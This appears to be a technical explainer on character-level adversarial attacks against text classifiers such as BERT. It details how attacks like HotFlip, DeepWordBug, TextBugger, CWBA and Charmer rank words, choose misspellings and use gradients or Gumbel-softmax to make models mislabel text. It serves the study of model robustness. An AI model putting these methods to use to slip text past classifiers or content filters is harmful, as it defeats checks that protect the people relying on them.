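# Character-level adversarial examples against text classifiers: how changes are located, constrained and checked with human readers

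## What is a character-level adversarial example?

A character-level adversarial example is a text in which someone has changed a few letters so that a classifier gives it the wrong label, while a person reading it still gives the right one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*. They had trained BERT, a language model from Google, to sort news by topic, and it correctly labelled a story reporting that "money managers are growing more pessimistic about the economy" as Business. The attack replaced the second "o" in "economy" with a zero, giving "econ0my", and the last letter of "cnn" with a look-alike from another script. BERT then labelled the story Sci/Tech, though a reader would almost certainly still label it Business.

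This example changes only two characters, fewer than most, so it shows a favorable case for the method. Across the news stories that Liu and colleagues attacked, the changes averaged about 17 character edits per story.

### What a classifier computes

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, describes a very small classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It turns each review into six numbers, including a count of words from a list of positive words and a count of words from a list of negative ones. It multiplies each number by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a score. The book's sample review contains three positive words ("enjoyable", "great" and "nice") and two negative ones, and scores 0.833. Another formula converts this score into a probability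 of 0.70 that the review is positive.

Jurafsky and Martin do not consider misspellings here, but the effect of one can be calculated from their numbers. Each positive word adds 2.5 to the score. Changing "enjoyable" to "enj0yable" stops it from matching the list of positive words, so the count drops from three to two and the score falls to −1.667. The probability that the review is positive is now 0.16. Changing one character has therefore reversed the label, while the review is as easy to understand as before.

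With more than two labels, a classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each label and picks the label with the highest score. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For example, it turns logits of 5, 3 and 1 into probabilities of about 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent. The classifier learns its weights by training on texts that people have already labelled. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call any number learned this way a parameter, and large models have billions of them.

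Two labelled text datasets recur in this field. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built AG News from the four largest categories of a web news archive (world, sports, business, and science and technology), with 120,000 stories for training and 7,600 for testing. SST-2 consists of film-review sentences that people marked as positive or negative. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a set of language-understanding tasks, includes a version with about 67,000 sentences for training and 1,800 for testing.

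### Why one letter matters to a transformer

A typo can mislead BERT, even though BERT has no list of positive words, because it can change the tokens the network receives. BERT is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Transformers normally take in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Strings that appear often in a large body of text get their own entries in the vocabulary, and a program called a tokenizer builds everything else from shorter entries. How a word is split into tokens affects every later step of an attack.

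Liu and colleagues use the example of "boston", a word common enough to be a single token. Changing the "t" to an "f" produces "bosfon", which is not in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces called subtokens: "bo", "sf" and "on". The first starts the word, while "sf" and "on" are attachable subtokens, meaning that they continue a word. BERT's vocabulary marks attachable subtokens with two hash signs to distinguish them from word-starting pieces with the same letters.

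The model first represents each token by its position in the vocabulary. This can be written as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a one at the token's position and zeros everywhere else. The model uses the vector to pick a row from a large table, and that row, a list of several hundred numbers, is the token's embedding. Training has adjusted the row for "boston" on every sentence in which the word appeared. When the spelling changes to "bosfon", the model instead uses three rows that were trained on quite different words. The table doesn't record that the two spellings differ by one letter. Later layers combine each token with its neighbours and can often recover the sense from the rest of the sentence, but they must do so without the row for "boston", which was the most informative.

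How much a typo harms a model depends on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (2025) compared language models with different tokenizers and found that misspellings tend to do more harm when the tokenizer keeps whole words as tokens, because one changed character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Tokenizers with smaller units split the correct and misspelled versions of a word more similarly.

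Some models skip this step and take characters directly. Zhang and colleagues built a network that has an alphabet of 70 characters and turns a text into up to 1,014 one-hot vectors, one per character. For this network, "econ0my" differs from "economy" in a single vector. The foreign look-alike in "cnn" would become a vector of zeros, the same as a space, because it is outside the alphabet. Zhang and colleagues suggested that such a model might learn common misspellings by itself. It may learn the typos people actually make, but that does not protect it against an adversary. Liu and colleagues point out that the first attacks to use a model's internals to choose character changes worked only on models with character input and could not be applied to transformers.

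### Counting the edits

TextBugger and DeepWordBug, two early attacks, rely on small changes of four types, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) lists as insertion, deletion, substitution and transposition. Applied to "economy", these could give "econnomy", "econmy", "econ0my" and "ecoonmy" respectively. The four types suit alphabets, but Japanese typing adds other errors, such as when software converts typed sounds into the wrong characters, and most attacks leave these out.

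Researchers mostly measure how far an altered text is from the original by edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, illustrate it with "Hello". "Helo" (one deletion), "Hallo" (one replacement) and "Helloo" (one insertion) are each at distance 1, while "Haloo" (two replacements) is at distance 2. Transposing two adjacent characters does not count as a single edit, so "doctro" is at distance 2 from "doctor" even though it is a single typing slip.

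The measure is crude in another respect. "Econ0my" and "econxmy" are equally far from "economy", though the first is much easier on the eye.

Even a tight limit on edit distance leaves an enormous number of possible texts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe each edit as filling one slot with one symbol. "Hello" has eleven slots, which are its five letters and the six gaps before, between and after them. With a 26-letter alphabet, each slot has 27 options, because it can also be filled with "nothing", which deletes a letter or leaves a gap empty. That makes at most 297 results, some of them duplicates. An AG News story can run to 844 characters, for which the same calculation gives up to about 45,600 texts for one edit and about two billion for two. Trying all the one-edit changes is slow but feasible. For more edits, an attacker needs a way to choose where to make them, and most attacks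 begin by ranking words or characters by their influence on the label.

### What the attacker can read and what the attack minimizes

Attacks differ in how much of the target classifier, the model under attack, they can inspect. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, while a black-box attack can only send texts and look at the output. *destroR* (2025), a set of attacks on Bangla-language classifiers, follows this usual division. According to Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, most black-box attacks on transformers need the class scores, which show whether an edit has moved the model slightly closer to an error. An attack that gets only the final label has much less information.

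White-box access mainly provides the gradient, which measures how fast the result of a calculation changes when each number entering it changes slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's parameters. An attacker instead computes the gradient for the input, to find which direction of change makes the model's answer worse. This works well for images, because a pixel can be made slightly darker, but a letter cannot be changed slightly into another letter. Transformers add a further difficulty, because the numbers in the calculation belong to tokens and no gradient exists for single characters. White-box attacks get around this by working with weighted mixtures of tokens, for which a technique called Gumbel-softmax supplies usable gradients.

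Whatever the access, the task has the same form. Let x be the original text, y its correct label and x′ the altered text. The attacker wants to

minimize loss(x′, y), subject to distance(x, x′) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest distance allowed and the loss is a number that gets smaller as the model gets closer to the desired error. Guo and colleagues also give a softer version, which drops the limit and adds a multiple of the distance to the loss, so that each further edit has a price. The difference has practical consequences. Liu and colleagues write down the problem with a hard limit, but what their program minimizes is a sum with penalties, and nothing in that sum forbids a heavily altered story if the model is stubborn.

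Both teams use the margin loss. Write s(y) for the score of the correct label and s(other) for the highest score among the wrong ones. Then

loss = max( s(y) − s(other) + κ, 0 )

where κ (kappa) is a positive number, the margin. Suppose a business story gets the invented scores below, first as written and then after one and two edits, and set κ to 2.

| Text | Business | Sci/Tech | World | Label given | Margin loss |
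|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Business | 5.0 − 3.0 + 2 = 4.0 |
| One edit | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | Sci/Tech | 3.5 − 4.0 + 2 = 1.5 |
| Two edits | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | Sci/Tech | 2.5 − 4.5 + 2 = 0 |

After one edit the label is already wrong, but the loss is still 1.5. The loss reaches zero only when the wrong label leads by the full margin, κ, and increasing the lead beyond that doesn't reduce it further. A wide margin helps keep the label wrong if a later step, such as turning a mixture of tokens back into ordinary text, shifts the scores. Liu and colleagues used a wide margin, setting κ to 7, when they attacked whole-text labels.

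Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead subtract the correct score from the best wrong one, without κ or the cut-off at zero, and look for the text that makes the result as large as possible. The values for the three rows of the table would then be −2, 0.5 and 2, and the attack can stop once the value is no longer negative. Without the cut-off, a clear success gets a higher value than a narrow one, which is useful for choosing among several candidate edits that fool the model.

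### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

The definition at the start of this section requires that the model makes an error, the edit is small, and people still give the text its original label. The formula covers only the first two conditions. Guo and colleagues include the third explicitly, counting a text as an attack if the model misclassifies it but a typical human would not. But programs cannot consult a typical human thousands of times per text, so they use edit distance instead.

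A small edit distance does not always mean that a sentence has kept its meaning. Guo and colleagues give the example of inserting the word "not", a one-word change that can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Character edits are usually safer because a misspelled word usually remains recognizable, but changing a single letter can also reverse the meaning. Replacing the "t" in "The film is not funny" with a "w" produces "The film is now funny", which readers will call positive, although the edit distance is only 1. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a paper on models that link text with images, describes a related case from earlier work in which changing one character turned one word into another and an image generator produced a different object.

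Abad Rocamora and colleagues call a classifier k-robust at a text if every text within edit distance k gets the same label, and they call any exception an adversarial example. By this definition, a classifier that correctly labels "The film is not funny" as negative and "The film is now funny" as positive is not 1-robust at the first sentence. Perfect robustness in this sense is therefore undesirable, and the definition is useful only if such pairs are rare among the texts an attack finds.

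A change that produces a real word can still yield a valid adversarial example. In a Yelp review, Liu and colleagues' attack changed one letter in each of four words: "rock" became "robk", "rings" became "riigs", "baby" became "bacy" and "stating" became "staging". BERT's label changed from positive to negative. "Staging" is an English word with a different meaning, but the review is still a football fan's boast about the Steelers and still obviously positive. A spell-checker or dictionary therefore cannot determine whether an altered text keeps its meaning either. The developers of TextAttack, a software library for running such attacks, claim only that constraints such as edit distance make it more likely that the meaning is kept. Only people who read and label the altered texts can confirm the third condition, and several teams have run such studies.

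### Attack success rate and adversarial accuracy

Papers report the outcome of an attack in two ways. Adversarial accuracy is the share of all test texts that the model still labels correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of texts labelled correctly before the attack that the model gets wrong afterwards. A stronger attack lowers adversarial accuracy and raises the success rate. Texts that the model mislabels even without an attack lower its adversarial accuracy but are excluded from the success rate.

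Anyone who knows the clean accuracy, the model's accuracy before the attack, can convert one into the other:

success rate = (clean accuracy − adversarial accuracy) ÷ clean accuracy

Liu and colleagues report that their attack cut BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1 percent to 3.2 percent. Dividing the 91.9-point drop by 95.1 gives a success rate of about 96.6 percent. DeepWordBug, the black-box attack they used for comparison, cut accuracy to 23.7 percent, a success rate of about 75.1 percent. Liu and colleagues attacked 1,000 stories drawn at random from the test set, so both success rates will be slightly off if the 95.1 percent refers to the full set.

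Adversarial accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack's success rate. If an attack succeeds 90 percent of the time, a model with 95 percent clean accuracy drops to 9.5 percent, and a model with 80 percent drops to 8 percent. The second model looks more fragile by adversarial accuracy, although the attack succeeded equally often on both.

The meaning of "success rate" also depends on the task. Liu and colleagues attacked models that label single words, such as the names in a sentence, and used the term for the percentage of names whose predicted label changed. In every version, a computer compares the model's answer with the original text's label, so changing "not funny" to "now funny" counts as a success even though it reverses the meaning.

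## How does an attack find the words or characters to change?

A text of 40 characters has 81 slots (the 40 characters and the 41 gaps around them). With an alphabet of 60 characters, an edit can put any of the 60 in a slot or leave it empty, so a single edit can produce at most 81 × 61 = 4,941 texts. Running the classifier on all of them before every edit is slow, so attacks narrow the search first. A white-box attack can estimate the effect of many changes from one gradient, while a black-box attack runs the classifier on a smaller set of trial texts and compares the scores.

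### Estimating a replacement from the gradient

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) estimates the effect of every possible character replacement from a single gradient. The classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector. Replacing character *a* with character *b* changes the entry for *a* from one to zero and the entry for *b* from zero to one.

The gradient contains a number for every entry, including the zeros, so it also covers characters that are not in the text. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that entry grew slightly. The loss here is the training loss, which rises as the correct label becomes less probable, so HotFlip tries to increase it, whereas an attack that uses the margin loss tries to bring it down. To a first approximation, the loss changes by the sum, over all entries, of the gradient times the change in the entry. Only two entries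 change, one by −1 and the other by +1, which leaves

estimated rise in loss = gradient entry for b − gradient entry for a

One story that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked reports that the South African township of Soweto is marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". The classifier labelled it World with 57 percent confidence. Suppose that, at the position of the "d" in "mood", the gradient entry is 0.2 for "d" and 1.7 for "P" (invented numbers). Replacing "d" with "P" should then raise the loss by about 1.7 − 0.2 = 1.5. If the entry for "n" were 2.0, changing "mood" to "moon" should raise the loss by about 1.8. But HotFlip would skip "moon" because it rejects any change that produces a word in its vocabulary, as such changes are more likely to alter the meaning. The real attack chose "mooP", and the classifier then labelled the story Sci/Tech with 95 percent confidence.

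The subtraction takes so little compute that an attack can do it for every character at every position. The gradient requires one forward pass, in which the classifier computes its answer, and one backward pass from the loss to the input.

HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of character replacements, because the rest of the word shifts one position right or left. For example, inserting "!" before the "t" in "past" gives "pas!t". This replaces the "t" in the fourth position with "!" and the empty filler symbol in the fifth with "t". HotFlip then adds up the estimated rises in the classifier's loss from all the replacements.

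A chain of several replacements is a bigger step than a single replacement, so their total estimated rises are not directly comparable. HotFlip therefore divides each total by √(2N), where N is the number of replacements. Suppose an insertion consists of two replacements with estimated rises of 1.5 and 0.5, and the alternative is a single replacement with a rise of 1.5. The insertion has the higher total, 2.0, but after the division it scores 2.0 ÷ 2 = 1.0 and the single replacement scores 1.5 ÷ 1.41 = 1.06, so HotFlip picks the single replacement. On AG News, about 80 percent of the edits it picked were replacements, and deletions outnumbered insertions two to one.

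### Choosing several edits

One edit is often not enough, and the best pair of edits may not include the best single edit. HotFlip therefore uses beam search. At each step, it computes a fresh gradient for each altered text it has kept, extends each text with further edits, and keeps a fixed number of the best results (the beam width). It scores a sequence of edits by adding up the estimated increase in loss from each edit, using the gradient of the text just before that edit.

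With a beam width of 10 and ten edits, a gradient-guided beam search takes about 100 forward and 100 backward passes. For a 200-character text and a 70-character alphabet, computing the exact loss of every candidate instead would take about 100 × 200 × 70 = 1.4 million forward passes.

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared beam search with greedy search, which keeps only the best text at each step. Beam search, with a beam width of 10 and a limit of 10 percent of characters changed, fooled the classifier on more than 90 percent of the stories, even when they counted only errors the classifier made with at least 90 percent confidence. Greedy search did worse, especially when only high-confidence errors counted.

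None of this carries over directly to BERT, because its gradient has entries for tokens but not for single characters. A misspelling can also change the number of tokens, and when it does, the altered text no longer lines up with the original position by position. Liu and colleagues' attack, CWBA, therefore first uses the gradient to choose words, then searches for new subtokens to put inside them.

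### Ranking words in a transformer

CWBA starts by computing the gradient of the margin loss at every subtoken. This gradient is a list of numbers, and CWBA reduces it to one number, its norm, by squaring the entries, adding them and taking the square root. A gradient of (3, −4), for example, has a norm of 5. The importance of a word is the average over its subtokens:

importance of word = average of ‖gradient of margin loss at subtoken‖

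The gradient norm discards signs, so it measures how sensitive the loss is at that word but doesn't show which replacement would help the attack. Averaging over subtokens can also hide a sensitive one. A word whose three subtokens have norms of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.3 gets an importance of 0.6 and ranks below a one-token word with a norm of 0.7, even though its first subtoken is the most sensitive in either word.

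CWBA computes the ranking once, from the original text. Against models that label the whole text, it starts with the top two words and searches for subtokens that lower the margin loss. If that fails, it adds the next-ranked word and tries again, up to 15 words. Against models that label single words, it changes only one or two words.

To test how much the ranking matters, Liu and colleagues chose words at random and left the rest of the attack unchanged. On AG News, BERT's adversarial accuracy rose from 3.2 to 54.2 percent, and the average number of character edits rose from 17.3 to 26.7. Removing the attack's constraints on length and appearance changed adversarial accuracy by less than one percentage point.

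They repeated the test on CoNLL-2003, a set of news sentences in which annotators have marked the names of people, places and organizations. They measured F1, which combines the share of real names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right. With random words, F1 after the attack rose from 9.1 to 59.4.

Much of the CoNLL result may come from simply choosing the right words to change. Liu and colleagues note that the attack usually changes the names themselves in this task, and a random choice of one or two words will often miss them. On AG News, random choice still fooled BERT on about 43 percent of the stories it had labelled correctly, leaving an adversarial accuracy of 54.2 percent. The ablation is strong evidence that CWBA needs some ranking of words, but we cannot tell from it whether the gradient norm is a better ranking than one obtained by querying the model.

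### Scoring words without a gradient

A black-box attacker can measure a word's importance by removing it and seeing how far the score for the current label falls. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) defined several scores of this kind for their attack, DeepWordBug, in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. Their example is the sentence "This is definitely my favorite restaurant". To score "favorite", the attack runs the classifier on two texts and subtracts the second result from the first.

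| Score | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Replace-1 | This is definitely my favorite restaurant | This is definitely my (unknown word) restaurant |
| Temporal head | This is definitely my favorite | This is definitely my |
| Temporal tail | favorite restaurant | restaurant |

The combined score is the head score plus a multiple of the tail score. DeepWordBug scores every word once, then gives each word a random misspelling, starting with the highest-scoring word, until it reaches its edit limit. The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text.

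A random misspelling was good enough because the word-based network in these tests mapped every word outside its dictionary to the same "unknown" entry. Changing "favorite" to "favoriet" therefore had almost the same effect as changing it to "favxrite". Replace-1 closely simulates the actual attack on such a network, but it only approximates an attack on BERT, because BERT receives a misspelled word as subtokens that may still carry part of the meaning.

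Gao and colleagues compared their scores with random choice and with a ranking by gradient size. They attacked a word-based LSTM (a network that reads text in sequence) and Zhang and colleagues' character network. The table gives the average relative fall in accuracy over eight datasets, with at most 30 character edits per text.

| Ranking | Word-based LSTM | Character network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7% | 11% |
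| Gradient | 16% | 22% |
| Replace-1 | 63% | 49% |
| Temporal head | 44% | 11% |
| Temporal tail | 68% | 32% |
| Combined | 64% | 30% |

The 16 percent average for the gradient is probably too low. Gao and colleagues report that accuracy on AG News fell from 90.5 to 48.5 percent, a relative fall of 46 percent, but they list the fall as 10 percent. If the accuracies are right, the average should be about 21 percent, still less than half of what the weakest query-based score achieved on that network. The head and tail scores were designed for networks that process text in order, and both did much worse on the character network, which does not.

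*TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) describes a white-box and a black-box version of its attack. The white-box version ranks words by the derivative of the model's confidence in the correct label with respect to each word. The black-box version first runs the classifier on each sentence alone, discards sentences that get a different label from the whole document, and sorts the rest by confidence. It then deletes one word at a time from the top sentence and ranks the words by the drop in confidence, moving on to the next sentence if necessary.

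This can save many queries. Ranking every word in a review of ten sentences with twenty words each takes about 200 queries. TextBugger needs ten to rank the sentences and about twenty to rank the words in the first one, and it may not need to go further. However, the attack may discard a sentence at the start because it means little in isolation, even though it matters in context.

Once it has chosen a word, TextBugger tries up to five changes and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most. Four are character changes: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, and replacing a letter with a look-alike or a neighbouring key. The fifth replaces the whole word with one of similar meaning, so TextBugger is not purely a character-level attack. Li and colleagues believe TextBugger needs to alter fewer words than DeepWordBug partly because it picks the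 best change, while DeepWordBug picks one at random.

In the TextBugger paper's tests on film reviews, changing a random 10 percent of the words fooled the three models between 0.8 and 2.7 percent of the time, while white-box TextBugger fooled them 80 to 95 percent of the time.

Later work has looked for ways to find the important words with fewer queries. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, compared several on attacks that replace words with synonyms. The attacks were run against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews averaging 215 words. When the attack found important words by deleting words one at a time, it took 425 queries per success. Another method repeatedly splits the text in half and keeps the half whose removal worsens the classifier's output more. It finds a word in far fewer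 steps, but the whole attack took 484 queries. Halving can miss important words, and the attack changed 9 percent of the text instead of 7.

Splitting by sentence first, much as TextBugger does, reduced the total to 362 queries, about 15 percent below the word-by-word method. But against the language model Llama 3, the sentence-based versions took between 436 and 459 queries, compared with 430 for the word-by-word method. Ranking words with fewer queries can increase the total if the ranking picks worse words.

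All these methods need the classifier's scores. For classifiers that return only a label, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, describe attacks that rank words in other ways, such as with a separate language model or a record of which earlier edits flipped the label.

### Testing every position

Words are a coarse unit for an attack that changes single letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that word-level or token-level information can be a poor guide to which characters matter, and their attack, Charmer, ranks the slots themselves. For each edit it goes through the following steps:

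1. Put a space into each slot in turn, either replacing the character there or filling the gap. If the slot already holds a space, delete it.
2. Record the loss for each of these trial texts and keep the 20 slots with the highest loss.
3. In those 20 slots, try every character of the alphabet as well as "nothing", and accept the edit with the highest loss.
4. Stop if the label is now wrong. Otherwise, start again from the altered text, with new tests of every slot.

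Charmer tests all 2L + 1 slots in a text of L characters, then tries every possible edit at the top 20. With 40 characters and an alphabet of 60, that makes 81 position tests and 20 × 61 = 1,220 candidate edits, or 1,301 runs of the classifier, compared with 4,941 for trying every edit. The gap grows with text length, because only the number of position tests in Charmer depends on it. For an AG News story of 844 characters and the 82-character alphabet that Abad Rocamora and colleagues used for that dataset, trying every edit would take 1,689 × 83 = 140,187 runs, while Charmer would take 1,689 + 20 × 83 = 3,349. These counts are for one edit, and Charmer repeats the process for each further edit. A faster version keeps only the top slot, so the 40-character text takes 81 + 61 = 142 runs.

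The number 20 came from an experiment on BERT with SST-2 sentences, which had 214 slots on average. Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed one edit and varied the number of slots from 1 to 70. The success rate kept rising, but only slowly after 20. Choosing the same number of slots at random worked much worse, and the position tests added only about a quarter of a second.

The space is a somewhat arbitrary probe. It may have little effect at a slot where a particular letter would have a large one, and Charmer will never try that letter. Such misses are probably not very common, at least for single edits on this model, since allowing more than 20 slots brought only small gains.

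### Why a large gradient can mislead

A gradient describes how the loss responds to a very small change in the text. Replacing "d" with "P" is a large change, because it switches one input entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, and the slope can be quite different by the end. Suppose the loss rises by 1.5t − 1.2t² as t goes from 0 for "d" to 1 for "P". HotFlip uses the slope at the start, so it estimates a rise of 1.5, but the actual rise is 0.3. For another replacement, the loss rises by 0.5t + 0.6t², so the estimate is 0.5 and the actual rise is 1.1. HotFlip would rank the first replacement higher, even though the second raises the loss more.

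This problem does not arise for a simple classifier. The film-review classifier in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook adds up weighted counts, so removing one positive word always lowers its score by exactly 2.5. Deep networks are less regular. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", their network's internal representation of the word was closest to those of "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the nearest neighbours. A one-letter edit can greatly alter a network's representation of a word, which makes an estimate based on the original text less reliable.

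CWBA's ranking has another weakness. A large norm means that the loss would change quickly if the embedding moved in a particular direction, but there may be no subtoken in that direction, or none that gives a plausible misspelling.

Gao and colleagues concluded from their comparison that the gradient is not a good measure of a token's importance. That conclusion seems too strong for transformers. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) attacked BERT with several rankings while holding the permitted changes constant. Their attacks replaced words with synonyms, so the results may not carry over fully to misspellings. On Yelp reviews with synonyms from the HowNet dictionary, the attack succeeded 91.9 percent of the time when it ranked words by deletion, 77.6 percent with the gradient norm and 72.3 percent in random order. With the WordNet dictionary, all three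 rankings succeeded about 54 percent of the time. The gradient ranking also needed fewer queries there, at 94 per successful attack compared with 238 for deletion.

The limit on changes probably explains why random order did nearly as well as the others for Yoo and colleagues, while random choice did so badly for Liu, Gao and Li and their colleagues. The attacks of Yoo and colleagues could continue through all the words of a review except common function words, so a bad order mostly led to extra changes. With WordNet synonyms, random order changed 11.2 percent of the words and deletion ranking 9.4 percent. CWBA has to stop after 15 words, and DeepWordBug was allowed 30 edits, so an attack that starts with the wrong words runs out of changes before it succeeds.

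### Why edits interact

Most rankings score each word or slot as if it were the only one to change. Even in the film-review classifier, though, the effect of an edit depends on what has already changed. Misspelling one positive word in the sample review cuts the probability of a positive label by 54 percentage points, from 0.70 to 0.16. Then misspelling a second positive word with the same weight cuts it by only 14 points, to about 0.02.

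In a deep network, interactions between words can also distort the ranking. If a review calls a film "superb" and later "brilliant", removing either word may hardly affect the label, because the other still supports it. A test that removes one word at a time would then rank both low, even if changing both would fool the model.

DeepWordBug and CWBA rank words once, while HotFlip and Charmer recompute their estimates after every edit. Yoo and colleagues tested the benefit of updating in synonym attacks. They compared a ranking by deletion, computed once, with a greedy search that tries every replacement of every remaining word before each change. The number of queries grows linearly with the number of words for the fixed ranking and quadratically for the greedy search. On Yelp reviews with WordNet synonyms, the greedy search succeeded 63.2 percent of the time with 1,480 queries, compared with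 54.3 percent and 238 queries for the fixed ranking.

The greedy search also changed far fewer words, 4.8 percent compared with 9.4 percent for the fixed ranking, on reviews that every method attacked successfully. Part of this gain comes from testing real replacements instead of deletions. The PWWS method, which considers the effect of the best replacement but still ranks only once, changed 6.1 percent. The remaining difference between PWWS and the greedy search suggests that updating the scores after each change also helps.

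Greedy search can still miss a pair like "superb" and "brilliant", because it keeps only one altered text and may never make the first of the two changes. Charmer has the same limitation. Beam search keeps several texts, so it is more likely to find such a pair, but it needs many more queries without a gradient. In the same test by Yoo and colleagues, a beam width of 8 raised the success rate from 63.2 to 67.3 percent and the number of queries from 1,480 to 9,674.

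## How can gradients choose replacement tokens when text is discrete?

Greedy attacks change one word or character at a time, so they can miss changes that only work together, such as replacing both "superb" and "brilliant". A gradient covers every position at once, so in principle an attack can use it to change several words together. But the gradient only gives a direction in which to move a token's embedding, and the resulting point is almost never the embedding of a real token.

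### Why a gradient step misses the vocabulary

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, and each token's embedding is a point in a space with several hundred dimensions. The other points in that space don't correspond to any token.

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, the original token is at (3, 1), and a token that would fool the classifier is at (2, 2). The gradient shows that the loss falls if the first number decreases and the second increases, so the attack moves the embedding to (2.8, 1.2). The classifier can process this embedding like any other and may even make an error. But no text has this embedding, so the attacker cannot turn it into a written example.

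One remedy is to round to the nearest real token, but this can undo the gradient step. *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2022) rounds after every step, choosing the token whose embedding points in the most similar direction. In the example, (2.8, 1.2) still points in nearly the same direction as (3, 1), so the attack returns to the original token. The text and its gradient are then unchanged, and the attack would keep repeating the same step.

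To prevent this, Sadrizadeh and colleagues keep a record of every text the attack has produced. If rounding produces a text on the record, the attack continues from the unrounded point, so that small steps add up. After three steps of the same size, the embedding is at (2.4, 1.6), which is closer in direction to (2, 2), so the token changes.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues also penalize the total distance that the embeddings move. They use the distance itself rather than its square, which keeps the changes to a few tokens. Moving ten tokens by 0.1 each adds the same penalty as moving one token by 1. With squared distances, it would add only a tenth as much, so the attack would tend to shift every token a little.

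The method produces whole-word replacements. In one news story, it changed "Linux" to "PC", and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model trained to sort news, switched its label from Sci/Tech to Business. In a restaurant review, it changed "0 for food quality" to "1 for food quality", which changed the label from negative to positive. Rounding is less suited to misspellings, because tokens with similar embeddings often have related meanings but not necessarily similar spellings.

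### Mixing tokens with Gumbel-softmax

A continuous relaxation avoids the rounding at each step by letting a position hold a weighted mixture of tokens. The attack keeps a score for every token in the vocabulary, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and gives the classifier the weighted average of the token embeddings. Changing a score slightly changes the average and therefore the loss, so the attack can compute a gradient for every score. It can then raise the scores of tokens that lower the loss, and choose a real token at the end.

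The risk is that a mixture may fool the classifier even though none of the tokens in it would do so alone. Gumbel-softmax reduces this risk by drawing random mixtures that can come very close to a single token. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, developed it for training neural networks that make random discrete choices, and *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) presented the same technique independently. The weight of a token is

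weight = exp((score + noise) ÷ T) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

where T is a positive number called the temperature. Each token gets its own noise, which a program generates by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log u).

This formula produces Gumbel noise. If a program adds the noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total, it picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. For example, scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 0 correspond to probabilities of about 31, 51 and 19 percent. Suppose the random numbers for one draw are 0.61, 0.26 and 0.22. The noise is then about 0.7, −0.3 and −0.4, and the weights are as follows.

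| Token | Score | Noise | Noisy score | Weight at T = 1 | Weight at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.993 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.007 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.11 | 0.000 |

At temperature 1, the exponentials of the noisy scores are 3.32, 2.01 and 0.67, and dividing each by their sum of 6.00 gives the weights. Dividing the noisy scores by a temperature of 0.1 instead gives 12, 7 and −4. Token A's score is then 5 points above token B's, so its weight is about 148 times as large as token B's.

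If the three tokens have embeddings (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 1), the classifier receives about (1.0, 0.8) at temperature 1, which is not close to any of them. At temperature 0.1 it receives (1.99, 0.01), which is almost exactly token A's embedding.

A low temperature therefore brings the mixture closer to real text but makes the gradient less useful. The rate at which a token's weight w responds to its own score is w(1 − w) ÷ T. For token A, this is 0.25 at temperature 1 and only 0.07 at temperature 0.1. If the noise had produced a near tie between A and B at the lower temperature, the rate would have been about 2.5. The gradient at low temperature thus depends heavily on the random noise. Jang and colleagues describe the same trade-off, and in practice they start with a high temperature and gradually lower it.

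Nearly vanishing gradients are also a problem in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which uses mixtures without noise to analyse how classifiers respond to small changes in a text. Close to a single token, the mixture weights barely change when the scores change, and the linear approximation breaks down for changes much smaller than a genuine paraphrase.

### GBDA: scores for every token at every position

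Guo and colleagues applied this relaxation to entire texts in their Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA). It uses a table of scores with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. With BERT's vocabulary, a 43-token story needs about 1.3 million scores.

Each row starts with a score of 12 or 15 for the original token and zero for all others. Each of the other 30,000 tokens gets very little weight, but together their weight adds up. At temperature 1 and without noise, a score of 12 gives the original token about 84 percent of the weight, and a score of 15 gives it about 99 percent.

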